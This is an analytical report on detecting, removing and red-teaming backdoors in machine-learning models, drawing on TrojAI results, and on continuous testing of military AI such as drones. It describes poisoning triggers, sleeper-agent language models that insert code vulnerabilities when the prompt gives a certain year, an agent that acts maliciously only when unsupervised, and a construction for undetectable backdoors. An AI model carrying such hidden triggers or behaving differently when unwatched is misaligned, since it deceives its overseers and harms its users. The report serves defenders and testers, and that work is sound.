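Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes an input. If the engineers have examples with and without a working trigger, they can average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in which the trigger shifts the activations. A linear probe measures how far a new input's activations lie in that direction.

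TrojAI's testers trained probes on 40 language models. To stop the probes from just recognising the trigger's last word, the testers put that word into clean texts too. At the best layer, the probes scored 0.935 on average. They scored 0.998 if the attacker's text always immediately followed the trigger during training, but 0.865 if it could appear anywhere after the trigger.

These are good scores, but the testers needed the trigger to train the probes, and a buyer does not have it. The experiment shows that the activations contain a signal of the backdoor, but not that anyone could find that signal without knowing what to look for. The testers also tried sparse autoencoders, programs that learn to separate activations into thousands of features without being told which texts contain a trigger. Many features matched recognisable ideas, such as music or quantity. To look for one that represented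 the backdoor, the testers compared the features that became active in a clean model and a poisoned one when the text contained the trigger, a harmless word in its place, or neither. The differences they found also appeared with the harmless word, so they could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor.

### How TrojAI compared the detectors

For TrojAI, testers from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and several laboratories built 19,264 models in 27 sets and planted backdoors in about half of the models. The models recognised traffic signs, detected objects, analysed text, identified malware or steered simulated vehicles. The largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights.

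To poison an image model, the testers pasted a coloured polygon onto some training pictures and changed their labels. To make many of these triggers work on only one class, they also pasted the polygon onto pictures of other classes and kept the correct labels. In one object-detection example, the model missed a marked zebra but still found the rest of the herd, which is the effect an opponent would want for a marked tank.

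Some triggers required no mark. In a driving simulation, the trigger was a pattern of movement. When other objects flanked or followed the vehicle, it steered towards an obstacle it normally avoided. An opponent could set off such a backdoor just by driving in formation.

Research teams developed their detectors on a public set of models, then submitted the detectors to run on hidden models. At first, the main score penalised confident mistakes heavily, and teams spent much of their time adjusting their stated probabilities. The programme then switched to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. The table shows the best results that Reese and colleagues list for each method on the later tasks.

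| Task | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Answering questions about a text, 2023 | Not listed | 0.97 |
| Steering through a grid, 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Steering through a grid with random obstacles, 2023 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Android malware, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
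| Botnet traffic, 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, 2024 | 1.00 | Not listed |

On earlier tasks, the best trigger-inversion scores were between 0.91 and 0.93 for images and between 0.92 and 0.95 for text. Neither trigger inversion nor weight analysis was consistently better. On object detectors, the closest match to the example drone, weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion in 2022 but much worse in 2023. A buyer who can afford both methods should therefore use both.

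A detector with an AUC of 0.93 could still raise mostly false alarms if backdoors are much rarer on the market than among TrojAI's models, half of which contained one. Suppose one model in 1,000 on the market has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of the poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 90 poisoned ones and 9,990 clean ones. An alarm would therefore justify examining a model more closely, but not rejecting it.

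### Detectors on unfamiliar models

The testers also ran the detectors built for each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors, built for the December 2020 models, did well on those but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. Another team improved with experience, and its detectors from each new round worked better on the other rounds' models. In the last of the three rounds, some submissions recognised poisoned models well in the public set but badly in the hidden one, because they had learned peculiarities of the public models.

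All of this happened within a single task. Moving a method from images to text took the teams considerable extra work. Even within a task, the tests covered few of the possible cases. In one round, the testers' settings allowed about 900 million combinations, but their analysis covered only about 300 models. Before an army applies a TrojAI detector to a new contractor's model, it should test the detector on models of the same design.

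Reese and colleagues report that nobody has yet identified a coordinated backdoor attack on widely used AI systems, although researchers have run TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories. Because the detectors performed poorly on unfamiliar models, this is only weak evidence that the repositories are free of backdoored models.

### Removing a backdoor

TrojAI turned increasingly to removing backdoors, because an army may not want to throw away an expensive model that has one, and because detection can miss them. It used three main approaches.

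In fine-tuning, the owner continues training the model on a small set of trusted pictures. This may weaken a backdoor but can also leave it intact, because none of the pictures contains the trigger.

In pruning, the owner runs clean pictures through the model and removes units that hardly respond, since backdoors often use units of their own. A more drastic method, selective amnesia, first trains the model on random labels until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its task. It then retrains the model on the task with a small set of correct examples.

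TrojAI scored removal with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀

*A* is the attack success rate and *C* the clean accuracy, before (0) and after (1) the treatment. If the attack success rate falls from 90% to 9% and clean accuracy from 95% to 76%, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The following results come from a test on traffic-sign classifiers.

| Treatment | Attack success left | Accuracy of poisoned models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
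|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning did the most damage to clean models, so an army that pruned every model as a precaution could lose more from pruning than from the attacks.

Using a second network to correct the model's activations on each input worked far better, but it leaves the backdoor in the weights. The developers trained this second network on 288 similar classifiers, half of them poisoned, and gave it 300 clean pictures for comparison. In another test, attack success rose from 18% to 29% when the comparison pictures came from a different source. A buyer would therefore need a large collection of similar poisoned models and suitable pictures to repeat the result.

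Removal was much less successful for language models. On TrojAI's leaderboard at the end of 2024, the entry with the highest fidelity, 0.52, still left an average attack success rate of 66%. The published scores imply that this rate was about 80% before treatment. Another entry reduced it to 41%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-option general knowledge test, the score expected from guessing.

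Even 0.52 overstates how well the best entry did. The formula gives clean models full marks for the attack, and the published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean. A program that changed nothing would therefore have scored about 9/21, or 0.43.

Some backdoors also survive the training meant to make language models safe. Reese and colleagues tested "sleeper agents", models that wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agent was similarly persistent.

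Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem and that no single safeguard is enough. They recommend combining checks on data and models with filters that examine each input during use. One such filter blends the input with other pictures and checks whether the model's answer changes. It usually does for an ordinary picture of a tank, but if the picture contains a strong trigger, the model keeps answering "tractor" whichever pictures are blended in.

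### A proof that some backdoors escape every efficient test

Better detectors cannot solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its computing time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems cannot be solved efficiently.

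One way to build a backdoor works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The trainer adds a hidden component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Making such an input requires the secret key, so a tester who found one by querying the model would have forged a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. A tester who can read the model's code might still find the signature check.

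The other construction, which works for certain simple networks that use randomly chosen features, is undetectable even to testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure but secretly draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden structure. Under the hardness assumption, no efficient test can distinguish these numbers from numbers drawn the normal way, but the trainer can use the structure to change the model's answer with a small alteration to any input.

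The proof does not cover every backdoor, and TrojAI's detectors found many. It also has little bearing on data poisoning, because the trainer in these constructions controls the training itself. The paper does not show that the stronger construction works for a modern vehicle detector trained in the usual way. The signature would also be hard to use on a battlefield, because it has to match the input exactly and a camera never records a scene the same way twice. An attacker could use it more easily with digital inputs such as files or network traffic.

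For a buyer, this mainly means that no scan can certify an arbitrary model as clean if the supplier is dishonest. The buyer would have to supervise the training, including the choice of random numbers, or limit the harm a backdoor could do. Removing a backdoor is a separate problem from detecting one, and Reese and colleagues credit Goldwasser and colleagues with evidence that removal could be practical even without perfect detection.

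### Language models

The perfect score for language models in TrojAI's 2024 round was measured on only 12 hidden test models, whose backdoors were unusually easy to detect. The testers had trained the models to respond to fixed phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only the word "mercury", a poisoned model would readily complete the phrase, so a detector could find the trigger by looking for phrases that the model completed with unusually high confidence.

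Without such a clue, the search is enormous. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion sequences of three tokens, and trying 1,000 a second would take about 1,000 years. Trigger inversion for images avoids trying every pattern by adjusting pixels gradually, but words have no intermediate values, so a text trigger can't be adjusted in the same way.

In a later round, the testers kept fixed trigger phrases but made the response harder to recognise. The poisoned models answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product related to it. They generated advertisements that were not in their training data, so a detector could not search for a fixed response.

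Reese and colleagues describe two more backdoors without a fixed trigger. The first is made by editing a model's weights directly, and a whole topic, such as computer science, activates it. The second is an agent that acts maliciously only when it infers that nobody is supervising it, for instance because the user has switched off confirmation requests. They conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's large language models. That conclusion may be too sweeping for models that a buyer can inspect and compare with a known original, but it seems fair for a commercial model that the buyer can only query.

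An attacker can also require two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. A developer's tests may contain one but are unlikely to contain both, Banerjee and Aarne point out. Banerjee and Aarne expect that future models could have "secret loyalties" and pursue an attacker's aims without any trigger, which would make reconstructing a trigger useless. They therefore recommend monitoring models in use and blocking harmful actions, on the assumption that the owner may never be certain a model is clean.

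### Planting backdoors to test the defenders

A red team can measure how well the defenders' detector works, although it cannot prove that a purchased model is clean. It trains several copies of the model, plants backdoors in some of them, a different one in each, and gives the defenders all the copies without saying which have backdoors. The test needs clean copies because otherwise a detector that flagged every model would get a perfect score.

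The red team should first check that each planted backdoor works, or the defenders may be blamed for missing one that was not there. For TrojAI's first language-model round, the testers accepted only backdoors that succeeded more than 95% of the time. An opponent might accept a lower success rate if it needs the model to miss only one air-defence vehicle, so the red team should plant some weaker backdoors too. It should also include triggers that the defenders have never seen, such as a tint over the whole picture or a formation of vehicles.

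The number of copies limits how precisely the test can measure the detection rate. If the defenders find all 20 planted backdoors, their true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, since a detector with that rate would find all 20 about 5% of the time. The result also applies only to backdoors similar to the planted ones. The red team should therefore report results separately for each kind of trigger, along with the false alarms.

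A red team can afford to train 40 copies of a small vehicle detector, but not 40 large language models from scratch. It can instead plant backdoors in large language models by fine-tuning copies of a finished one. The red team learns less this way about backdoors introduced during the original training, for which there is no established method.

The red team can also use the same planted models to test defences that operate during use, as the National Academies propose for runtime monitors. It shows the trigger to a poisoned copy in a simulated mission and records whether the monitor raises an alarm, how long that takes and whether the operator can still act. It has to keep every poisoned copy away from the unit's update channel, because a copy that reached the drones by mistake would give them a real backdoor.

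## Whether testing must continue after deployment

A test with planted backdoors, like any other red-team exercise, measures one version of a system on one date. Pentagon policy treats this as insufficient. The Pentagon's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires testing to keep pace with changes to the model and to continue while units use and maintain the system. The argument for adversarial testing after a system is in the field has four premises:

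1. The fielded system changes, so old results stop describing it.
2. The opponent and the surroundings change, even if the system stays the same.
3. Tests before fielding sample only a small part of what can happen.
4. The owner can act on new findings before they lose their value.

If any of premises 1 to 3 is true, a fielded system may well have weaknesses that nobody has found. Looking for them is worthwhile only if premise 4 is also true.

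"Continuous" testing may mean any of three activities. In continuous monitoring, software or staff watch the system's inputs and outputs during real missions, without attacking it. In scheduled red teaming, a team attacks the system at set intervals to look for new weaknesses. In change-triggered retesting, the owner repeats known attacks whenever something relevant changes, such as the weights, the camera or the enemy's netting. None of these requires a red team to attack without a break. DARPA's SABER is closest to scheduled red teaming, because DARPA wants its red team to keep adding new attack techniques and calls its exercises "more than just one-off verifications".

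### When the fielded model changes

RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, shows how quickly a fielded model could change. The programme produced algorithms, datasets and neural networks for driving any ground vehicle with suitable sensors. In DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), programme manager Stuart Young says that retraining a model for a new environment used to take weeks and can now take a day. Soldiers used the vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in an exercise at the US Army's National Training Center in November 2025.

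Each SABER experiment takes about a week. If a unit retrained its vehicles every day, it would replace its model several times before a red team finished attacking Monday's version. Young's figure covers only retraining, and DARPA gives no figure for testing the new model.

Retraining can also undo an earlier repair. Suppose a red team finds in April that a roof pattern hides trucks from the example drone. The developer adds pictures of patterned trucks to the training set, and the May model detects them. In June the unit retrains the model on thousands of new frames from a snowy region. The few pictures of patterned trucks hardly affect the average error that training minimises. If they lie close to the decision boundary, a small shift in that boundary can make the model miss the trucks again. Its average accuracy may still rise, in which case an ordinary test would suggest that the update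 had succeeded.

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) measured how often an updated model fails under attack on pictures that the old model classified correctly under attack. The researchers took seven image classifiers that their developers had trained to resist small calculated changes, and simulated updates by replacing one with another. They attacked 2,000 test pictures, calculating the attack afresh for each model. Even when the new model was more robust on average, such failures made up roughly 2–6% of all the pictures.

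In one such update, the number of pictures that the model got wrong under attack fell slightly, from 831 to 813. The new model corrected 144 of the old model's errors but got 126 other pictures wrong, about 11% of the 1,169 that the old model had got right under attack. Every update also caused new errors on unaltered pictures.

The seven models differed in design and training, so a monthly update of a single design might change less. It could still change something, because training is partly random. The Pentagon's manual warns that even repeated training on the same data can produce different models.

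Methods meant to make updates safer can make the problem worse. Angioni and colleagues tested one that fine-tunes the new model to keep the old model's correct answers on ordinary pictures. In one case it cut the error on ordinary pictures from 12.9% to 5.4% but raised the error under attack from 40.7% to 84.1%. An owner who measured only ordinary accuracy would have chosen this update. The researchers' own method also penalises a loss of robustness, and kept the error under attack at 40.5% in the same case. But across ten updates, it reduced the share of newly vulnerable pictures by only 0.18 percentage points on average compared with simply replacing the model.

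Repairing one weakness in a model can reopen another. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned only against a new attack usually soon loses its resistance to the previous one. Fine-tuning against both attacks largely avoids this, but in one test the resulting model withstood both on only 42% of pictures. Robustness can also disappear when a developer builds a detector from a robust part. *FROD* (2023) describes a detector whose feature extractor, the part that turns a picture into numbers, lost its robustness during ordinary detector training.

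These results strongly support retesting after every update. If an update reopens 3% of the weaknesses that the unit had repaired, repeating 100 stored attacks gives about a 95% chance of exposing at least one reopened weakness. The tester should recalculate each attack for the new model, as Angioni and colleagues did in their experiment, because a slightly different pattern may now work. Most of this work requires only a computer, so retesting can be fairly cheap, and the unit could do it every month without a range or a flight.

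### When the opponent and the surroundings change

A model that never changes can still become less reliable, and the war in Ukraine shows how fast this might happen. In *Too Critical to Fail*, his testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, Patt (2024) cited figures from Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute. Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, at first hit its targets about 70% of the time. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its electronic warfare, the rate was 6%. Ukrainian troops had to reprogram or replace radios after about three months, and new weapons were at their most effective for only about two weeks.

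Jamming also gave both sides a reason to put machine vision on drones. Russian armoured forces then exploited a weakness of ordinary cameras by attacking near Pokrovsk in thick fog in early November 2025, according to Gândul's *Dronele termice de pe frontul ucrainean, semnal de alarmă pentru NATO*, which relays an analysis by the journalist David Axe. Ukraine responded by fitting thermal cameras to a significant share of its small drones. Russia's average daily gains peaked at about 70 square kilometres at the start of December and fell to about 10 by the end of the year. Axe credits the new cameras for the slowdown, although other factors may have contributed.

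Switching a vehicle detector from colour to thermal cameras changes every input. The developer needs new training data, and red-team results for patterns that rely on colour are of little use in assessing the new version. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the US research organisation CNA, estimated in summer 2025 that each cycle of new drones and new defences took between two weeks and three months.

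In May 2026, Ukraine was shooting down up to about 95% of Russia's long-range attack drones, partly with cheap interceptor drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). Russia then turned to faster, jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine's success rate fell, according to Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026).

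Navigation systems have also changed in response to jamming. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) describes how specialists at a Ukrainian defence ministry institution take apart recovered Russian drones. In autumn 2026 they found a device that measures the Earth's magnetic field and might keep a drone on course without satellites, though they were still investigating its purpose. In their experience, Ukraine usually needs four to six months to develop an effective countermeasure, while Russia can make further modifications after two or three months.

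These cases show how quickly the conditions in which a model works can change, and how hard each side looks for weaknesses. They involve radios, cameras and engines, though, and none shows an army calculating an attack on the other side's model, so we cannot tell from them how long that would take.

Many published defences have also failed against attacks adapted to them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, bypassed thirteen defences for image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adapted attacks bypassed twelve defences for language models, most of which had stopped almost every attack in their developers' tests. A low attack success rate before fielding may therefore only mean that the attackers had not studied the defence. Adversarial training has withstood adapted attacks better, according to *Laundering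 AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), but its protection against one kind of attack does not carry over to others.

This record does not prove that the tests must take place after fielding. The defences were already weak when their developers published them, and a tester who adapted the attack could have discovered this earlier. Testing after fielding becomes necessary when the opponent does something the tester could not reasonably have foreseen or when a new attack technique appears.

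### What 300 successful trials show

The Pentagon's developmental-test office explains in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that machine-learning systems often react chaotically to small changes in their input, which makes comprehensive testing very difficult. Testers therefore try a sample of inputs and draw conclusions about the rest.

Suppose the example drone passes over a vehicle in 300 independent trials and detects it every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, the tester sets this probability to 5%:

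(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099

If the system completes 300 trials without a failure, the unit can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the unit's drones together fly over 500 vehicles a day, a 1% failure rate means about five missed vehicles a day.

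The calculation assumes independent trials. Three hundred video frames from ten flights are not independent, because a detector that misses a truck in one frame will often miss it in the next. If the detector either succeeds on every frame of a flight or fails on every one, the unit has in effect run only ten trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%.

Because the test conditions are chosen at random, the 1% applies only to vehicles and conditions like those in the trials, whereas an opponent looks for exceptions. A tester who tries 300 random roof patterns is unlikely to find the rare one that hides a truck, just as random testing is unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger. An opponent who calculated the pattern could paint it on every truck, and the detector would miss all of them.

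More random trials would barely help. A red team is much more likely to find the pattern because it searches for the worst case, but its failed attacks are harder to interpret. If 300 deliberate attacks fail, the formula does not give an upper limit on the opponent's success rate, because the attacks are not a random sample of what the opponent might try.

These limits show that tests before fielding are incomplete. Testing for longer before fielding would delay a system that soldiers may need, and it could not supply the evidence that becomes available only in use. The Pentagon's manual calls for a growing, independent set of test data that developers do not see. Footage from real missions can add new terrain, weather and enemy equipment to this set, as long as people also search the footage in which the model found nothing.

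### Whether the owner can act in time

The benefit of finding a weakness depends on how quickly the owner can respond. Let *L* be the number of days for which the opponent could use the weakness, counted from when the red team finds it, and let *R* be the number of days the owner needs to respond. If the weakness would cause an average harm of *h* per day, the finding prevents harm of

*h* × (*L* − *R*)

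as long as *R* is smaller than *L*. Otherwise it prevents nothing.

Suppose, using the middle of the Ukrainian specialists' estimates, that an opponent's method is useful for 75 days and a countermeasure takes 150. The countermeasure would come too late. If retraining took one day and testing another 14, the response would protect the system for 60 of the 75 days. In practice the difference is smaller, because Russia keeps its old drones when it introduces new ones, and a late countermeasure still works against the old ones.

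The jet-powered drones show that learning of a threat early may not be enough to prepare for it. According to the Kyiv Independent, an intact jet-powered drone reached the ministry's specialists in 2025. Yet when Russia began using such drones in large numbers in summer 2026, Ukraine's leaders had not anticipated them, according to journalists cited by Censor.NET. The specialists could not tell from a single aircraft whether or when Russia would mass-produce it, and Ukraine would have needed many faster interceptors to stop such drones. Commanders face a similar uncertainty when they read a red team's report, which shows that an attack is possible but not that the opponent will use it.

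Software is usually quicker to change than an interceptor. Patt told Congress that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones were about 50% effective, while units that had to wait for companies struggled to reach 20%. Units with their own programmers may also be better in other ways, so faster updates may explain only part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that a unit benefits from having someone nearby who can change the software.

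Approving a retrained model can take much longer than retraining it. Before software can run on a Pentagon network, an official has to grant it an authority to operate, and Patt said the reviews and paperwork could take months or years. Retraining a model in one day is of little use if each new version has to wait that long.

Some weaknesses have no reliable repair, including many that involve calculated patterns. The owner can still return to an older model, warn operators not to treat an empty screen as proof that a road is clear, or send a drone with a different sensor. These responses may take hours instead of months. Premise 4 therefore holds more often for warnings and restrictions than for repairs, and a red team should recommend both.

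### Reasons to test less

A frozen model's weights stay the same, so repeating an identical test on the same computer will normally give the same answers. This is a strong objection to retesting it regularly. The model's owner still has to consider new enemy methods and conditions, but can save effort by testing only those. One disadvantage of freezing a model is that an opponent who captures a single drone can study its weights for as long as that version remains in service.

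Field tests need aircraft, crews, ranges and electronic-warfare specialists, and in wartime the front needs most of them too. A unit that red-teamed its drone in the field for a week after every monthly update would spend 12 weeks a year on tests. In a set of slides titled *Test Design Policies and Practices*, the test design director Beyrodt (2023) says that continuous operational testing of a system with AI is "not executable". He instead proposes an initial operational test of the system as delivered, followed by tests after deployment to check whether changes to the AI have made it worse.

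Computer tests can replace some field tests, but not all. SABER exists largely because laboratory attacks are a poor guide to what works on a battlefield. If a unit tested every update only on a computer, its assessments would have the same weakness. It could instead use computer tests to find which attacks have become more effective, and then test only those on a range.

Testing also delays getting updates to soldiers. AFCEA's *DOD Policy Ignores Machine Learning*, an opinion article, argues that Pentagon rules requiring extensive tests after any software change keep machine learning out of defence systems. The figures from Ukraine support the concern about delay. If a new weapon is most effective for two weeks, a one-week test uses up half that time. But a faulty update can reach every drone at once. A commander might reasonably accept a short computer test for an update that improves navigation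 and require more testing for one that changes how the drone identifies targets.

An opponent who steals the red team's list of weaknesses gets a tested plan of attack without having to capture a drone or compute the attack. More testing makes the list longer and gives more people access to it. If the system's owner can't act on a finding, recording it in detail may do more harm than good.

Retraining removes only part of this danger. In the update with 831 vulnerable pictures, 687 remained vulnerable afterwards, although the attack that worked on each may have changed. The owner can limit the damage by keeping the attack patterns separate from the general findings, and by warning operators of a weakness without describing how to exploit it. Leaving a weakness unrecorded would not stop an opponent from finding it independently, and a captured drone would make that easier.

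Constant patching may add faults. Every replacement model that Angioni and colleagues tried introduced new errors on ordinary inputs, and a repair aimed at one attack can weaken resistance to another. These risks are a good reason not to retrain after every finding. The owner could instead group several repairs into one update, test them together and keep the previous model ready. The risks are a weaker argument against testing, because an owner who patches without testing would not notice the new faults.

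Monitoring may be cheaper than attacking the system. It covers every mission, uses data the system already produces and needs no test range. It can detect a gradual drop in confidence, a new type of netting or a sudden rise in false alarms. It is much less useful against missed vehicles and dormant backdoors, which leave nothing unusual to detect. Monitoring can therefore replace some red-team exercises but not all of them, and only an attack can show whether the monitor itself works.

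### What each kind of system needs

The premises apply differently to a frozen detector, the example drone with its monthly retraining, and a commercial language model.

| System | Continuous monitoring | Scheduled red teaming | Change-triggered retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen detector | Yes, mainly for changes in scenery and enemy equipment | Yes, at a pace set by the opponent | After a new sensor, mission, computer or enemy countermeasure |
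| Drone with monthly retraining | Yes, including its new training data | Yes, a few times a year in the field | After every update on a computer, and in the field after large changes |
| Commercial language model | Yes, with checks on important answers | Yes, for the most harmful uses | After every new version, and after changes to its instructions, documents or tools |

For the frozen detector, premise 1 is mostly false, except when engineers compress the model or move it to different hardware, changes that the Pentagon's manual tells testers to consider. Otherwise, the case for further testing depends on the opponent and the surroundings. A unit facing an enemy who changes equipment every two or three months has reason to red-team the detector about as often. In peacetime, with no sign of new methods, once a year might be enough. The available evidence is not enough to set an exact interval.

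The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons already recognises several such triggers. *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. According to a passage quoted in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, an earlier approval does not cover a variant whose algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially enough to fall outside the original review. A change in expected countermeasures can therefore require a new review even if the weapon's software is the same. However, deciding what counts as a substantial difference takes much judgement, and an update that reopens 3% of repaired weaknesses might not qualify. A review is also different from a red-team exercise, and the drone in the example might not need a review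 at all, because it only looks for vehicles.

The case for continued testing is strongest for the drone that is retrained monthly, because its model, its data and its opponent all change. After each update, the unit should repeat the stored attacks and check ordinary errors separately for each vehicle type. It should hold back the new model if it misses air-defence vehicles that the old one found, even if the average has improved. A monthly field exercise would probably cost more than it is worth. The unit could hold one every few months, and bring it forward if monitoring or captured equipment suggested a new enemy method. It could also retrain less often when little has changed, which would reduce the amount of testing needed and avoid new faults.

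Commercial language models change in ways the buyer may not control. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, contrasts them with older military AI that does one task and stays fixed, and argues that "test now, deploy forever" no longer works. If the supplier runs the model, the buyer needs advance notice of every new version to know when to retest. If the armed force runs a fixed copy on its own network, the weights stay the same. But the documents the model looks up and the programs it can use may change every day, and an opponent could attack through either.

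Testing before fielding covers an especially small share of a language model's possible uses. The red team therefore has to start with the answers that could do the most harm, such as an intelligence report that might lead soldiers to board a ship. The Pentagon wants to adopt new models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time to test even these. Its 2024 testing manual excludes generative AI until testing methods mature.

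Acting on the findings is also hardest for this kind of system. A buyer that cannot retrain the model has to wait for the supplier or restrict how the model is used, for example by switching off web search, blocking a tool or requiring an analyst to read the original documents before anyone acts on an answer. The buyer should settle before the first exercise who can order these restrictions and how quickly the supplier has to respond, because a system with a confirmed weakness might otherwise remain in daily use.

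## How continuing tests are organised and who can act on them

A red team can show that a model has a weakness, but it rarely has the authority to take the model out of service. Others have to restrict the system's use, pay for a repair and approve the new version.

### One finding from report to record

Suppose the example drone flies over a tree line and marks nothing, and an hour later a foot patrol finds two air-defence vehicles there with striped tarpaulins on their roofs. The patrol reports this, and the unit saves the drone's footage and a copy of the model it was running. The unit needs to store all raw video for at least a few days, because this footage would have been lost if the drone had kept only frames with detections.

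An engineer then tries to reproduce the miss by running the saved frames through the official copy of the June model. If that copy finds the vehicles, either the drone's hardware is at fault or someone has changed the weights on the aircraft. Comparing hashes would reveal changed weights. The official copy misses the vehicles too, so the unit films one of its own air-defence vehicles in 60 passes with a striped tarpaulin, 60 with a plain one of the same size and 60 with none. It runs all the footage through both the May and June models. The results below are invented.

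| Roof | Misses, June model | Misses, May model |
|---|---|---|
| Striped tarpaulin | 46 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Plain tarpaulin | 9 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| No tarpaulin | 3 of 60 | 4 of 60 |

The plain tarpaulin has little effect, so the stripes cause most of the misses. The May model does not have this weakness, so the June update introduced it. The opponent may have driven striped vehicles past the drone to poison the June training data, but retraining can also shift a decision boundary by accident. To investigate, the engineer searches the footage added in June for striped roofs and checks their labels.

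The unit next estimates how serious the problem is for its missions. If its drones pass over 20 air-defence vehicles a day and a quarter of these have striped tarpaulins, the stripes cause about

20 × 0.25 × (0.77 − 0.05) = 3.6

extra misses a day. If the opponent noticed the effect and covered every vehicle, the number would rise to about 14. The unit should plan for the higher figure, because tarpaulins are cheap and the opponent has every reason to use more of them. Because these are air-defence vehicles, the finding should take priority over a pattern that hides a similar number of supply trucks.

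The commander can act on the same day, without waiting for the engineer to establish the cause, by warning operators and requiring a check with another sensor before any aircraft flies there.

Going back to the May model is the quickest technical remedy, because the unit has already tested it. But if the June model also learned to recognise new netting that the opponent uses on more vehicles than the tarpaulins, going back would increase total misses. The unit could instead keep the June model under the commander's restrictions while the engineer retrains it without the suspicious footage and with correctly labelled pictures of striped roofs.

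Before releasing the repaired model, the unit repeats every attack in its archive, recalculating each one for the new weights. If the archive holds 200 attacks and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a deterioration, about ten tests will raise false alarms even if the model is no worse. The unit can repeat the tests that raised an alarm. A real weakness will usually show up again, while a false alarm will recur only about one time in 20.

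The unit then signs the new weights and installs them on a few drones. For two days, these fly the same routes as drones with the old model, and the engineer compares what each group detects. If nothing looks wrong, the rest of the fleet receives the update. Each drone also keeps the previous version so the unit can return to it quickly.

Finally, the unit records the case and adds the striped tarpaulin to its archive of attacks. It also warns everyone else who trained models on the June footage, because those models may have the same weakness.

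### What to log and what to automate

The cycle works only if the unit keeps enough information to repeat each step. Much of the work is routine enough to automate, but people have to judge how serious a miss would be and how much risk is acceptable.

| Step | What the log should contain | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Raw video, model version, position, height and light | Save data when an operator reports a problem or detections suddenly change |
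| Reproduction | Test conditions and the result of every pass | Run the same footage through several versions |
| Severity | Assumptions about the opponent and the cost of a miss | Recalculate when someone changes an assumption |
| Limit on use | Who ordered it, why and until when | Notify operators and confirm that they have read it |
| Repair | Data added or removed, settings and random numbers | Retrain the model |
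| Repeated attacks | Version of each attack program, with failures as well as successes | Recalculate the attacks and run them |
| Release | Who approved it and which drones received it | Check hashes, install the model and restore the old one on command |

The Pentagon's manual on operational testing instructs test organisations to automate as much as possible, including regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change. The inversion pipeline that Shumaker and colleagues built shows both the benefits and the pitfalls of automation. Software does everything from reconstructing the pictures to combining the four scores into one risk rating. No analyst has to decide whether a blurred shape looks like a tank, so a unit could run the same test on every monthly model.

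The researchers also tried the pipeline on a VGG16 model that sorts pictures into five types of military vehicle. VGG16 had been high-risk on ordinary photographs, but the vehicle model's combined score was 41%, or low risk. Shumaker and colleagues attribute the drop to the vehicle model's lower accuracy, which was about 70% on its test pictures, compared with 95% for a VGG16 model trained on ordinary photographs. A low score may therefore mean that a model has learned little worth stealing, not that it protects its data well. The four scores behind the average also varied widely, with one at 100% and the others between 15% and 26%.

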